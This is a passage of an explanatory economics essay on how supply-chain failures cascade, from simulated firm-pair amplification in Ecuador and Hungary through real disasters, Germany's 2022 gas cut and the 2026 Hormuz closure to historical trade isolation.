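A flood or a war can close many firms at once, and the combined damage may be greater than the sum of the separate losses. Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026) studied this in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, using 2015 tax records for 86,385 firms in Ecuador.

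They explain the effect with a diagram of six firms. Two suppliers sell to a factory, which sells to three other firms. If one supplier fails, the factory loses half its output and its three customers lose a quarter each, while the other supplier carries on. If the six firms are the same size, the average loss is (100 + 0 + 50 + 25 + 25 + 25) / 6, or 37.5 per cent, close to the 40 per cent given for the diagram. The result is much the same if only the other supplier fails. If both fail, the factory has nowhere else to buy, so it and its customers stop, and the loss is 100 per cent.

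The researchers divide the loss from a joint failure by the sum of the two separate losses and call the result the amplification factor. In the diagram it is 100 / (40 + 40), or 1.25. Some real pairs of firms had much higher factors:

| Firms that fail | Sum of separate losses | Loss when both fail | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two suppliers in the diagram | 80% | 100% | 1.25 |
| The two largest cargo handlers in the seafood trade | 7.2% | 6.7% | 0.9 |
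| The largest cargo handler and a smaller rival | 6.7% | 35% | 5.2 |
| The most amplified pair in Ecuador | 0.36% | 94% | 257 |

The factor can be below 1 because two failures often harm the same customers, and a factory already stopped for lack of one part loses nothing more for lack of another. Market share is also a poor guide to which pairs are dangerous. Among the cargo handlers, the largest firm and a smaller rival do five times as much damage if they fail together as the two largest do.

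In the pair with a factor of 257, one firm is a small supplier to a high-risk firm like those in the Hungarian core, and the other is a large competitor of that supplier. If the small supplier fails alone, the simulation assumes that its customer can easily buy elsewhere. If both fail at once, too little supply remains, so the high-risk customer stops and most of the economy stops as a result.

Such pairs are extremely rare. Of two million pairs that the researchers picked at random, only 0.14 per cent had a factor above 4, and most of those would do very little damage in total. Averaged over all pairs, a joint failure does only 0.71 per cent more damage than the two separate failures added together. To find the worst pairs, the researchers simulated shutting down random groups of 100 or 500 firms, kept the groups whose failure did at least three times the expected damage, and removed firms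 one at a time to see which ones mattered. They left out 95 firms that were already very risky alone. Among the rest, they found about 30 pairs whose joint failure would destroy more than 80 per cent of output, or roughly one pair in 120 million.

Those odds are less reassuring when failures aren't random, as when an earthquake hits neighbouring factories or an enemy with access to the tax records chooses which firms to attack. In more than half of the 32 most destructive pairs examined, the two firms were in different industries and did their damage by weakening a third industry that both affected. A regulator who checked only whether two competitors might fail together would miss these pairs.

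The significance of the factor of 257 depends on whether the high-risk firms are as dangerous as they seem. In the simulation, Ecuador has 64 firms whose individual failure would cut output by more than 80 per cent, far above the 23 per cent in Hungary. *Inferring firm-level supply chain networks with realistic systemic risk* (Fessina, Cimini and colleagues, 2024) used Ecuador's records from 2008, counted only links worth more than $22,300, and found that each of the ten riskiest firms put 40 to 50 per cent of output at risk. Ecuador is unlikely to have become that much more fragile in seven years, so much of the difference probably comes from which sales count as links. The 80 per cent figure is also doubtful because no ordinary private company's failure is known to have cut a country's output by four-fifths.

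### What happened in real disasters

Natural disasters allow researchers to measure how far failures spread, because they hit firms whether or not their finances are weak. In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) studied 41 American disasters up to 2013, each of which did more than $1 billion of damage and lasted less than a month. Listed American companies have to name any customer that provides more than a tenth of their sales, so they could tell which firms had a supplier in a disaster area. They compared those firms' sales growth with that of other firms, before and after the disaster. They left out customers within 300 miles of the supplier, because the same disaster might have hit them directly.

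When a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points. Their sales didn't rise above normal afterwards, which suggests that the customers had lost the business and not just postponed it. For every dollar of sales that the suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40. Disasters had no such effect in years when the two firms weren't trading with each other, so the supply link seems to have caused the losses.

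The losses were significant only when the supplier made something specialised. Barrot and Sauvagnat measured specialisation in three ways: whether the supplier's industry made goods without a standard market price, whether the supplier spent heavily on research, and whether it held many patents. Their result supports the distinction between inputs that are easy and hard to replace. But the ESRI studies measure how replaceable an input is by industry and market share, which may be the wrong measures, because a supplier can have a tiny share of a broad industry and still be the only firm that makes a particular valve.

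The customers' other suppliers lost sales too, because a factory that can't get one part stops ordering the rest. ESRI tracks missing inputs and missing orders separately, so it doesn't capture this effect. In that respect, the simulations may understate the damage.

The Japanese earthquake of 2011 gives a better view of what happens further along the network. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used a credit agency's records of who supplied whom, which covered about half of all Japanese firms and almost all those with more than five employees. They compared sales growth in the following year at firms with different numbers of steps between them and the disaster area. Relative to more distant firms, growth fell by:

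- 3.8 percentage points at customers of firms in the disaster area
- 2.8 points at those customers' own customers
- 3.1 points at suppliers of firms in the disaster area
- 2.1 points at those suppliers' own suppliers

So the harm to each firm shrank by about a quarter to a third with each step, and it kept shrinking further out. The total damage need not have shrunk at the same rate, because a firm may have ten customers and a hundred customers' customers. To estimate the total, the researchers fitted a model of the whole economy to the data. The disaster cut Japan's economic growth that year by 0.47 percentage points. Without any supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the cut would have been 0.21 points. The links therefore more than doubled the damage, but that is far less than the sixteenfold average in the Hungarian simulation. One figure concerns GDP and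 the other sales, but that difference can't explain most of the gap.

The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6 per cent of Japan's output, so a disaster in the industrial heartland might be much worse. Carvalho and colleagues used their model to estimate the effect of the earthquake that seismologists expect in Tokai, a manufacturing centre. They estimated a somewhat over 10 per cent chance that it would cut growth by around 2.2 percentage points within thirty years. That would mean a recession, but Japan would still have almost all of its economy.

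Individual firms can suffer much more in the first few months. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, studied American factories owned by Japanese companies, which relied heavily on parts from Japan. Their output fell roughly one for one with their imports. The elasticity of substitution was therefore close to zero, and the factories behaved much as the ESRI simulation assumes. Carvalho and colleagues, who studied Japanese firms generally over a full year, found that firms could partly replace one supplier's goods with another's. The American factories may also have been unusually inflexible, because they used parts that their parent companies had designed for them.

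### Why the simulations give larger losses

Much of the gap seems to come from how long disruptions last. ESRI measures how much output could be lost if a firm stayed shut and the disruption kept spreading, but it doesn't measure how long either would last. If a failure cut output by 23 per cent for two weeks and output then recovered fully, the year's output would fall by only 0.9 per cent. Japan's industrial production fell by about 15 per cent in March 2011, a record for a single month, but recovered most of the loss within several months.

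Firms also hurry to repair a plant that many others depend on, whereas in the simulation a failed firm never reopens. The earthquake badly damaged a factory in Naka that belonged to Renesas, one of the main makers of control chips for cars. Renesas's customers and other companies sent as many as 2,500 people a day to help with repairs, and the factory resumed production at the start of June, less than three months after the disaster.

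The simulation also leaves out inventories, because the tax records don't show them. It has no prices either, so an essential factory can't outbid a less important one for scarce steel. A supplier that loses a third of its output cuts deliveries to every customer by a third. Firms in the simulation can't import replacements for missing parts, although Hungary is a small country that trades a great deal with its neighbours. Fialkowski and colleagues note that the largest cascades might take months to unfold, giving firms time to adjust, and in that case they regard their results as an upper bound.

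That seems right for a disaster in one country with healthy neighbours. It is less clearly right for a worldwide crisis, because the simulation also leaves out bank failures, foreign shortages and the lost orders that Barrot and Sauvagnat found. The measured disasters are an imperfect check too, because they hit whichever firms were nearby, and perhaps none of those belonged to a high-risk core. But among 41 American disasters and one of the largest earthquakes on record, at least one very likely closed an important supplier.

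### How quickly firms change suppliers

The simulations treat the network as fixed, but firms often change suppliers. Reisch, Borsos and Thurner (2025), in *Supply chain network rewiring dynamics at the firm-level*, followed Hungarian firms month by month from 2014 to 2022. On average, 55 per cent of the supply links in one year were gone by the next, and new links more than replaced them. The researchers conclude that the economy is resilient partly because its firms are used to finding new partners.

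This average is only partly encouraging, because it includes many purchases that hardly matter, such as stationery. When Reisch and colleagues looked only at lasting relationships, about 77 per cent survived a year. Among the largest of these by value, 98.8 per cent survived from one month to the next, or about 87 per cent a year. Among the smallest, about 61 per cent survived a month.

In a normal year, a firm can change supplier when it suits, usually while the old supplier is still available and several others want its business. After a disaster, it has to compete with every other firm that has lost the same supplier. There is some evidence that firms still manage to switch. In an early version of the earthquake study, Carvalho and colleagues found that firms with partners in the disaster area tended to start trading with new ones.

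New links also tend to go to firms that already have many. In the Hungarian data, a supplier with twice as many connections as another in its industry is slightly more than twice as likely to attract a new customer. So firms that replace lost suppliers may come to depend on the same few large ones.

The study of turnover also casts some doubt on the 32 high-risk firms, because Reisch and colleagues found no group of firms with equally high risk in the network of lasting relationships for January 2017. A map of a whole year's sales may combine links that never existed at the same time, such as a factory's links to a supplier it dropped in March and to the one it hired in April. But the lasting network contains only about 19,000 firms, so the group may not have appeared because some of its members were missing from the network.

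### Making the network safer

Firms that are changing suppliers anyway might be able to do it in a way that reduces the danger to other firms. Zelbi, Ialongo and Thurner (2025), in *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring*, tested this on parts of the Hungarian and Ecuadorian supply networks, each with about a thousand firms.

Their program picks two customers in the same industry that buy from different suppliers in another industry, and swaps the suppliers. If two bottlers exchange sugar merchants, each bottler still gets as much sugar as before, and the program limits the change in any merchant's total sales to 20 per cent. It then recalculates the average ESRI and keeps the swap if the average has fallen. It occasionally keeps a swap that raises the average slightly, because a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck.

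After many thousands of swaps, the average risk fell by 50 per cent in Ecuador's soft drinks network, 42 per cent in its seafood network, 33 per cent in Hungary's car industry and 16 per cent in its food industry. When the program made swaps at random and kept them all, the average stayed within about 10 per cent of its starting value. The existing networks therefore seem to be no safer than randomly rearranged ones, which fits Manheim's argument that firms spend too little on resilience.

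The swaps might be expensive in practice, because the program ignores distance, quality and price and treats any two firms in the same industry as interchangeable. Zelbi and colleagues also chose parts of the networks that had plenty of alternative suppliers. They suggest small financial incentives to steer ordinary turnover in a safer direction, but they don't estimate how much this would raise prices or lower productivity. Reducing ESRI is also useful only if it measures a real danger.

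It may be simpler to deal with the few riskiest firms. Diem and colleagues recommend that these firms have a second supplier for every critical product and keep larger inventories. Both measures would help even if the simulations exaggerate how far failures spread, and only a few dozen firms in a country the size of Hungary would have to pay for them.

Someone would first have to identify those firms, and only a few countries collect the necessary records. Belgium, Ecuador, Hungary and Spain have them from value added tax, which the United States does not levy. Brazil, Japan and the Netherlands have something similar from bank payments. Fessina and colleagues tested whether a government could manage with less data. They reconstructed Ecuador's network statistically from each firm's total sales and its purchases from each industry, without the names of its suppliers, and correctly identified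 seven of the ten riskiest firms. That would be good enough to draw up a list for closer inspection.

All these maps end at the national border. Reisch and colleagues cite an estimate that the world has 300 million firms and 13 billion supply links, most of which researchers can't see. Hungarian tax records might show that a car factory relies on a local chip importer, but they wouldn't show that the importer relies on a single plant in Dongguan.

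## What the pandemic, the 2022 gas cut and the Hormuz closure did

The three largest supply shocks of the 2020s all crossed borders, so no single country's tax records could have mapped them. Covid-19 disrupted factories and ports from 2020, Russia stopped sending gas to Germany in 2022, and in 2026 a war closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. People had published forecasts of the damage in each case, and we can now compare those forecasts with what happened.

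### The chip shortage of 2021

Korowicz argued that a severe influenza pandemic could set off the same kind of runaway collapse as a banking crisis, starting with sick or frightened workers staying at home. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 but passed its 2019 level the next year. Covid-19 killed far fewer people of working age than the pandemic he had in mind, so it only partly tested his argument. Still, food supplies, power and banking continued even though lockdowns kept hundreds of millions of healthy people away from their jobs for weeks.

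The best-known shortage came a year later, in car factories. Car makers had cancelled chip orders in spring 2020 when sales collapsed, and chip makers sold the capacity to companies that made laptops and games consoles. Car sales then recovered sooner than the car makers had expected, and they had to wait behind those companies for chips. In March 2021 a fire closed part of the Renesas chip factory in Naka, which the 2011 earthquake had also damaged.

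Forecasters underestimated this shortage. In January 2021 the consultancy AlixPartners expected it to cost car makers $61 billion in sales that year, then raised its estimate to $110 billion in May and $210 billion in September. S&P Global later put the loss at about 9.5 million vehicles, or roughly a tenth of a normal year's production.

Car makers put the chips they had into their most profitable models, sold some cars without heated seats, and parked thousands of nearly finished trucks until parts arrived. Tesla rewrote its software so that its cars could use other chips. American used-car prices rose by about 40 per cent in a year. By 2023 the world was making more vehicles than in 2019. For several months car makers could find almost no substitutes for the missing chips, but the damage stayed mostly within their industry, since people could keep driving their old cars.

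### Germany without Russian gas

Russia supplied more than half of Germany's imported gas in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germans argued about whether their economy could cope if they stopped buying Russian gas. Rüdiger Bachmann and eight colleagues, in *What if?* (2022), estimated that an immediate end to all Russian energy imports would cut German output by 0.5 to 3 per cent in the short run. They thought Germany could buy oil and coal elsewhere but would have to manage with about 30 per cent less gas.

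How much that matters depends on the elasticity of substitution. Suppose gas is worth 1 per cent of output and its supply falls by 30 per cent. The formula for an input with a constant elasticity then gives these losses:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 0.05 | 11% |
| 0 | 30% |

Industry leaders believed the true figure was near the bottom of this table. Martin Brudermüller, who ran the chemical company BASF, warned that a sudden cut-off could destroy the German economy and bring its worst crisis since the Second World War. Chemical plants use gas as a raw material as well as a fuel. He said BASF would have to shut its huge Ludwigshafen site if gas supplies fell below half of what it needed. The economist Tom Krebs thought the national loss could reach 12 per cent. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on the economists'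 models.

Germany never imposed the embargo, but Russia cut deliveries through its main pipeline in June 2022 and ended them around the start of September. Over the following winter Germans used roughly a fifth less gas than usual. Power companies burned more coal, Norway sent more gas, and in December Germany opened its first terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which arrives by ship. BASF made less ammonia and bought more, and its Ludwigshafen site stayed open. The economy shrank by about half a per cent over the winter.

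In *The Power of Substitution* (2023), Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann concluded that the economists had been right. Production in the industries that use the most energy fell by up to a fifth, but manufacturing as a whole fell much less, because most factories use little gas and could import the products that take a lot of gas to make.

Krebs and Isabella Weber disagree, arguing that Germany had months of extra deliveries to fill its storage, a mild winter and very large subsidies, none of which would have been guaranteed under an embargo in April. They also find that output was about 4 per cent below its earlier trend. Moll and his colleagues answer that Germany ended the winter with its storage about two-thirds full, so it could have done without the gas that Russia delivered between April and August.

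The reply about storage is persuasive, although a colder winter would have left less spare gas. The 4 per cent figure is harder to judge, because rising interest rates and weak Chinese demand also slowed Germany's economy. Even if the gas cut caused the whole loss, it would be only slightly above the top of the economists' range and far less than the destruction Brudermüller feared.

Germany adapted partly because European buyers outbid Pakistan and Bangladesh for shiploads of LNG, which contributed to long power cuts in both countries in 2022. A rich country that loses one supplier can do this, but the outcome is less clear when a shock reduces everyone's fuel supply at once, as the Hormuz closure did.

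### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Before the 2026 Iran war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day went through it, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026). That was about a fifth of the world's oil, and the strait carried a similar share of the world's liquefied natural gas (Tan, 2026, *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*). The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and normal traffic through the strait stopped.

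World oil production fell by 12.8 million barrels a day, or 12 per cent, between February and April, according to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (May 2026). The Arab embargo of 1973 removed less than half as many barrels a day.

How badly the closure hurt each producer depended on whether it could export by another route. Arab News' *Global energy investment to hit record $3.4tn despite Middle East conflict* explains that Iraq and Kuwait have no real alternative to the strait, whereas Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have pipelines to ports outside it. In April, Kuwait pumped about a fifth of its agreed production target and Iraq a third, while Saudi Arabia and the Emirates pumped about 70 per cent of theirs.

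In mid-June the United States and Iran agreed to end the war, with Iran reopening the strait and the US Navy lifting its blockade of Iran, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IEA Sees Gradual Hormuz Recovery Tipping Into Significant 2027 Surplus*. At the start of July ships and pipelines were carrying 20 million barrels a day out of the region. The ceasefire then broke down, and later in the month exports fell to around 12 million barrels a day, according to the August edition of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026). By 14 August, after attacks on two more ships, transit was again close to a standstill (Saul, Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran*).

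Since then, oil exports have recovered much better than shipping. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reports that on 3 December the number of ships crossing with their tracking signals on was 6 per cent of the pre-war average of about 138 a day. Gulf producers exported about 13 million barrels of crude oil a day in November, about 80 per cent of the pre-war level, according to Naharnet's *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast but the situation is fragile* (2026). Crude exports had almost fully recovered in October before falling again.

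The two figures are compatible because many tankers now cross in secret. They sail at night, with their tracking signals and the crew's mobile phones off, along a lane near Oman that American forces protect. In the Gulf of Oman they pump their oil into other tankers bound for Asia, then go back for more. About two-thirds of the region's exports leave this way. The rest goes by pipeline to Yanbu on the Red Sea and Fujairah on the Gulf of Oman.

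| 2026 | World oil supply, million barrels a day | Total fall in stocks since the war began, million barrels | The strait |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 107.9 | 0 | Open until the 28th |
| April | 95.1 | 246 | Almost closed |
| July | 101.5 | 410 | Busy for a few days, then almost closed |
| October | 105.4 | 462 | Secret and guarded crossings |

The arrangement is expensive and dangerous. Naharnet reports that 26 seafarers have died at work since the war began and that Iran's attacks hit at least 33 vessels in November. Iran has also added tugs to its target list, apparently to stop them rescuing damaged tankers. Shipping a barrel to Asia has cost as much as $37, more than five times the pre-war rate.

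### How the world managed with less oil

From March to September, world oil supply was on average 8 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). Demand was 5 million barrels a day lower in the second quarter and 3.8 million lower in the third, an average of 4.4 million. So a little over half of the adjustment came from people using less oil.

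Stocks provided roughly another 2.4 million barrels a day, based on figures in *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩* (Cui, 2026), which puts the total fall in stocks at 462 million barrels after a rise of 52 million in October. Most of the remaining gap probably reflects the surplus before the war, when some of the oil produced went into storage.

Producers elsewhere also helped limit the fall in supply. Exporters around the Atlantic, including the United States, Brazil and Canada, shipped 3.5 million barrels a day more in spring than in February, mostly to Asia. The United States temporarily waived sanctions on Russian oil already at sea. Meanwhile, China's seaborne crude imports fell by 3.6 million barrels a day between February and April, and Japan's by 1.9 million.

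North Sea crude for prompt delivery peaked at $144 a barrel, about as high as the 1980 peak adjusted for inflation. In mid-April buyers were paying $35 more for it than for Brent futures, which are contracts for oil delivered later. The gap suggests that traders expected the shortage to ease. By early May it had narrowed to $3, although the strait was still shut.

Oil demand reached its low point in May, 5.8 million barrels a day below the previous year, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA revises down 2026 oil demand forecast*. Some of the drop was deliberate, as governments adopted measures to save fuel. But petrochemical plants, which turn oil and gas products into plastics, couldn't get enough raw material, and refineries cut back because the crude they normally process wasn't arriving.

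By October oil supply exceeded demand for the first time since the war began. Some shortages continued, because crude oil has to be refined before lorries can use it. The war had damaged refineries, and attacks on Russian refineries reduced the supply of diesel further. Stocks on land were still falling that month, while the amount of oil in tankers at sea rose. The IEA was relying on governments to release emergency stocks of diesel until refineries caught up.

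### Shortages that came and shortages that didn't

Jet fuel did run short. Its price nearly tripled in spring, and airlines flew much less than normal. In July, jet fuel exports from Russia, the Middle East and Asia were 670,000 barrels a day lower than a year earlier, a loss equal to 34 per cent of world trade in the fuel. For diesel, the loss was about 20 per cent of world trade. Gulf exports of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), the bottled fuel that many Asian households cook with, were still short in November.

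Natural gas is harder to reroute than oil. Saudi Arabia can pipe oil to the Red Sea, but Qatar liquefies its gas on the Gulf coast and has to ship it from there. Countries coped by drawing on gas reserves, switching to other fuels and cutting demand, according to an International Monetary Fund (IMF) briefing described in the Irish Examiner's *IMF*. Prices stayed high, and in September many countries still needed to refill their reserves before winter. Any serious gas shortage in Europe or East Asia may therefore still lie ahead.

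Fertiliser prices also rose sharply. Gulf producers, who make nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas, normally supply about a third of world trade in urea, the most common kind. In November the IEA warned that fertiliser shortfalls and a strong El Niño, a weather pattern that brings drought to parts of Asia and Africa, threatened food security, according to Xinhua's *Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy outlook, accelerates electrification* (2026). Fertiliser is already short, but any resulting food shortage would appear only after farmers had harvested the crops grown without it.

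The threat to helium supplies has turned out to be less serious than it looked. Qatar extracts about a third of the world's helium as a by-product of its gas, and liquid helium boils away within weeks in its shipping containers. A long closure could therefore have stopped South Korea's chip factories, which buy much of their helium from Qatar. But in October the IMF expected South Korea's economy to grow by 3.3 per cent in 2026, largely because of foreign demand for its chips (Hou, 2026, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*). That forecast would be very hard to explain if a lack of helium had shut the factories for long.

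Aluminium falls in between. Smelters in the Gulf make about 9 per cent of the world's supply, and most have to ship their raw material in and the metal out. They also can't easily pause, because if the power fails for more than a few hours, the molten metal sets inside the equipment and restarting takes months. Disruption in the Gulf helped push metal prices to their record in May, but the world did not run out of aluminium, and smelters elsewhere make ten times as much.

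The worst predictions seem to have failed mostly where users could find another supplier, or where each unit of output needs very little of the input. A chip factory can pay several times the usual price for helium with little effect on the cost of a chip, but the same increase in the price of jet fuel would greatly raise the cost of a flight.

### What happened to growth

The IMF publishes forecasts for the world economy several times a year, so readers can follow how its expectations changed during the war.

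| Forecast | Assumption about the war | World growth in 2026 | In 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, if there had been no war | None | 3.4% | |
| April, main forecast | Disruption fades by mid-2026 | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| April, adverse case | Energy prices rise further and stay high | 2.5% | |
| April, severe case | More damage to energy facilities | About 2% | |
| July | War winds down in mid-July | 3.0% | 3.4% |
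| October | Conflict lasts longer | 3.1% | 3.4% |

In April the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) tied its two worse cases to a longer war. The war did last longer, and the assumption behind the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) proved wrong within weeks. But growth didn't fall to 2.5 per cent. In September IMF spokeswoman Julie Kozack said the world had weathered the energy shock better than the fund had feared, though the risks remained high. In October the forecast for 2026 was back at its April level, even with oil above $100, according to *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026). So forecasters underestimated how long the disruption would last and overestimated how much it would harm total output.

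The estimated economic losses from the war are far too small to amount to a collapse. Hulten's theorem implies that the loss is roughly oil's share of world output multiplied by the fall in supply. At an assumed pre-war price of $70 a barrel, oil is worth about 2.3 per cent of world output. The IEA expects supply to be 4.5 per cent lower in 2026 than in 2025, which gives a loss of 0.023 × 0.045, or about 0.1 per cent of output. The IMF's April figures put the loss of growth from the war at 0.3 percentage points, three times as much, but they also include the effects on gas, inflation and confidence.

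However, the October figure overstates how well the world coped with losing oil. The IMF attributes the slight improvement since July mainly to investment in AI infrastructure, such as data centres, which raised the forecasts for some rich countries and for hardware suppliers, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. This investment would probably have happened without the war, and growth would then have been higher than 3.4 per cent. The war may therefore have reduced growth by more than 0.3 points, with the AI boom hiding part of the loss. Building data centres also raises world output without easing diesel shortages in countries such as Bangladesh.

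AI investment can only be part of the explanation. The fund also credits producers who raised output, ships that took new routes, the use of stocks, government help with energy bills, and economies that now use less energy per unit of output than they did decades ago. Economists point to the same adjustments in the oil shocks of the 1970s, and this time many of them happened within months.

### Who went without

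World growth figures show little about who bore the loss. More than 4 billion people live in countries that normally get over 30 per cent of their oil through Hormuz, according to the IEA's November outlook. Some of those countries, such as Japan, are rich and could outbid others for the remaining oil. Poorer importers faced the same high prices with less money and, in many cases, heavy debts.

The IMF expected this from the start. In April it left its growth forecast for advanced economies roughly unchanged and cut the one for emerging and developing economies by 0.3 percentage points. In its severe case, the harm to emerging and developing economies was almost twice as large as the harm to advanced ones. By October it expected growth in advanced economies to rise from 2.0 per cent in 2025 to 2.1 per cent in 2026, and growth in emerging and developing economies to fall from 4.5 to 3.7 per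 cent. Part of that fall comes from the countries at war and from Gulf exporters that lost sales, so it overstates the harm to poor importers. But the fund also singled out low-income countries as vulnerable, according to Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026).

Growth has also become very concentrated. Hou reports that 32 economies account for 95 per cent of the world's growth in the October forecast, compared with 54 in the April forecast, and that the IMF lowered its forecasts for about 47 per cent of economies.

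Figures for world oil demand also do not distinguish between rich and poor users. A German family taking fewer trips and a farmer in Pakistan unable to run an irrigation pump both count as lower demand. An economist can therefore be right that the world adapted well even if a poor country had a disastrous year.

### Losing one route, and losing several

The closure is strong evidence that the world can lose most of the traffic through its most important oil route for many months without a general breakdown. But other conditions made the loss much easier to withstand. Nearly nine-tenths of the world's oil was still available in the worst month. Banks went on issuing letters of credit, power stations and chip factories kept running, and oil companies outside the Gulf could hire the workers and equipment they needed to pump more.

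The episode also doesn't settle Zeihan's claim about the US Navy, since American forces guard the lane that most of the oil now uses. The blockade of Iran shows that the navy can stop trade as well as protect it. The episode does count against the idea that shipping ends once the sea becomes dangerous, since owners have kept sending tankers through repeated attacks for the high pay.

In September, a second oil route came under threat. Much of the oil that avoids Hormuz reaches the sea at Yanbu, and tankers taking it south to Asia have to pass Yemen through the narrow Bab el-Mandeb strait. Yemen's Houthi movement, an ally of Iran, threatened and attacked ships with Saudi links. Gnana (2026) reports in *Oil flows through Strait of Hormuz rise on Saudi pivot* that Red Sea traffic plunged and Saudi Arabia moved oil back to Hormuz. Combined traffic through the region's three main oil chokepoints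 was 61 per cent below its pre-war level. Oil kept flowing because neither route closed completely, but the same conflict threatened both Saudi Arabia's original route and its backup, which is the weakness Manheim warns about.

Diesel is another example of two failures coinciding. Russia's refineries could have replaced some of the diesel that the Gulf no longer supplied, but Ukraine was attacking them for reasons unrelated to Hormuz, so buyers lost both sources in the same months. Diesel is still scarce, although crude oil is plentiful again. This resembles the pairs of firms in the Ecuador simulations that do far more damage when they fail together, though on a much smaller scale than the worst simulated cases.

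Gulf governments are now paying for better alternatives to the Strait of Hormuz. The IEA counts new pipeline projects that could carry around 7 million barrels a day past the strait, and it expects reliance on the strait to fall considerably by 2035 if the danger lasts. Naharnet quotes an estimate that Gulf countries will spend $20 billion to $30 billion on such pipelines over the next four or five years. At the worst freight rates, shipping 7 million barrels a day to Asia costs about $30 a barrel more than before the war, or roughly $77 billion a year. If the capacity and spending figures describe the same projects, the pipelines would save as much as they cost in about four months of a crisis like this one.

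Given that calculation, it is odd that nobody built the pipelines earlier. A closure of Hormuz was among the most widely discussed risks in the world, and the countries that depended on the strait most were rich enough to act. Manheim's argument that people buy too little resilience fits this case well, because much of the benefit of a spare pipeline goes to customers abroad. The Gulf governments changed their minds only after a disaster, and the new pipelines will take years to build and could become targets.

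None of these shocks tested the loss of many essential inputs at once. Nearly every adjustment in 2026 relied on a part of the economy that was still working, such as American oil, Chinese solar panels, South Korean tankers or European credit. If a war over Taiwan had cut off advanced chips in the same year, or a financial crisis had frozen credit, some of that help would have been unavailable. No formula based on the loss of oil alone can be used to estimate how much worse the result would have been. Oil stocks would also give less protection if another shock came soon, because governments and companies have used up 462 million barrels that will take time to replace.

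## What happened to countries cut off from trade for years

In 2026 the world lost part of its oil supply for some months. A few countries have gone without much of their foreign trade for years, and their experience is a better guide to whether isolation makes a society lose technology or only makes it poorer.

### The American embargo of 1807

The United States cut itself off from foreign trade in December 1807, when Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports. British warships were seizing American merchant ships and forcing sailors into the Royal Navy, and President Thomas Jefferson hoped to change British policy by withholding trade. Exports of American goods fell from $49 million in 1807 to $9 million in 1808. Imports fell less, by nearly half, because Congress let ships that were already abroad bring cargoes home.

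Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, estimated the cost from monthly prices. Cotton, flour, tobacco and rice that Americans could no longer export became about 27 per cent cheaper at home, while imported goods became about a third more expensive. At the new prices, the imports of 1807 would have cost $113 million and the exports that paid for them would have sold for only $66 million, so losing this trade cost Americans about $47 million. Irwin subtracted $9 million for customs revenue and foreign borrowing, and about $5 million for what people saved by making or buying something else. That left $33 million, or about 5 per cent of output, with a plausible range of 4 to 6 per cent. An earlier version, Irwin (2001), gave 8 per cent, so the estimate is fairly rough.

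During the US embargo of 1807–09, workshops around Philadelphia made more cloth, glass and soap, but the East Coast could not grow its own coffee. One index of industrial output fell by 17 per cent, entirely because of declines in shipbuilding, flour milling and other industries that depended on trade. The House of Representatives had voted 82 to 45 for the embargo. By February 1809 only 33 members wanted to keep it, and Congress repealed it the next month.

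A modern country would probably lose more than 5 per cent. Americans in 1808 grew their own food and burned their own wood, and much of what they imported was sugar, tea and wine, which no factory needed. The embargo also ended after 14 months, before many tools had worn out.

### When Soviet suppliers stopped delivering

The countries of the former Soviet Union lost far more in the 1990s, although nobody had blockaded them. In ten of the fifteen, official output in 1996 was less than half its 1989 level. Part of that fall was business that had moved into the unrecorded economy, but a study that allowed for this still found a fall of 35 per cent by 1994. Many economists had expected the end of central planning to raise output.

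Blanchard and Kremer (1997), in *Disorganization*, offered an explanation for the fall in output after Soviet central planning ended. Soviet factories often knew of only one supplier for an important part, and planners could order that supplier to deliver. Without the planners, firms had to bargain, and each had to make its part before it could settle a price. By then only one customer could use the part, and that customer could hold out for half of what it was worth.

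Suppose a finished machine sells for 100, and four firms work on its components in turn before the final assembler. The assembler pays the fourth firm 50, the fourth pays the third 25, the third pays the second 12.5, and the second pays the first 6.25. The first firm therefore can't offer a mine more than 6.25 for metal. If the mine can get 7 abroad, it exports the metal and the chain stops producing. The mine is slightly better off, but the economy now has output worth 7 instead of 100. With only two firms before the assembler, the mine would need a foreign offer above 25 to leave, so longer chains break more easily.

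A contract that all the firms signed in advance would prevent this, and so would a second customer for each part. Rich countries have working courts and more rival suppliers, and their firms often cooperate because they expect to deal with each other for years. The new states had little of any of these, though their factories, workers and mines were all still there.

To test the idea, Blanchard and Kremer compared the output of 159 goods in nine formerly communist countries between 1992 and 1994. They counted a product as complex if its makers bought from many different industries, which put medical equipment near the top and cotton products at the bottom. Output fell by 46 per cent on average. The extra loss for complex goods was modest, with a product one standard deviation more complex than average losing roughly another 3 to 8 per cent. The measure of complexity is crude (it ranks logging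 above railway equipment), so the true effect could be larger.

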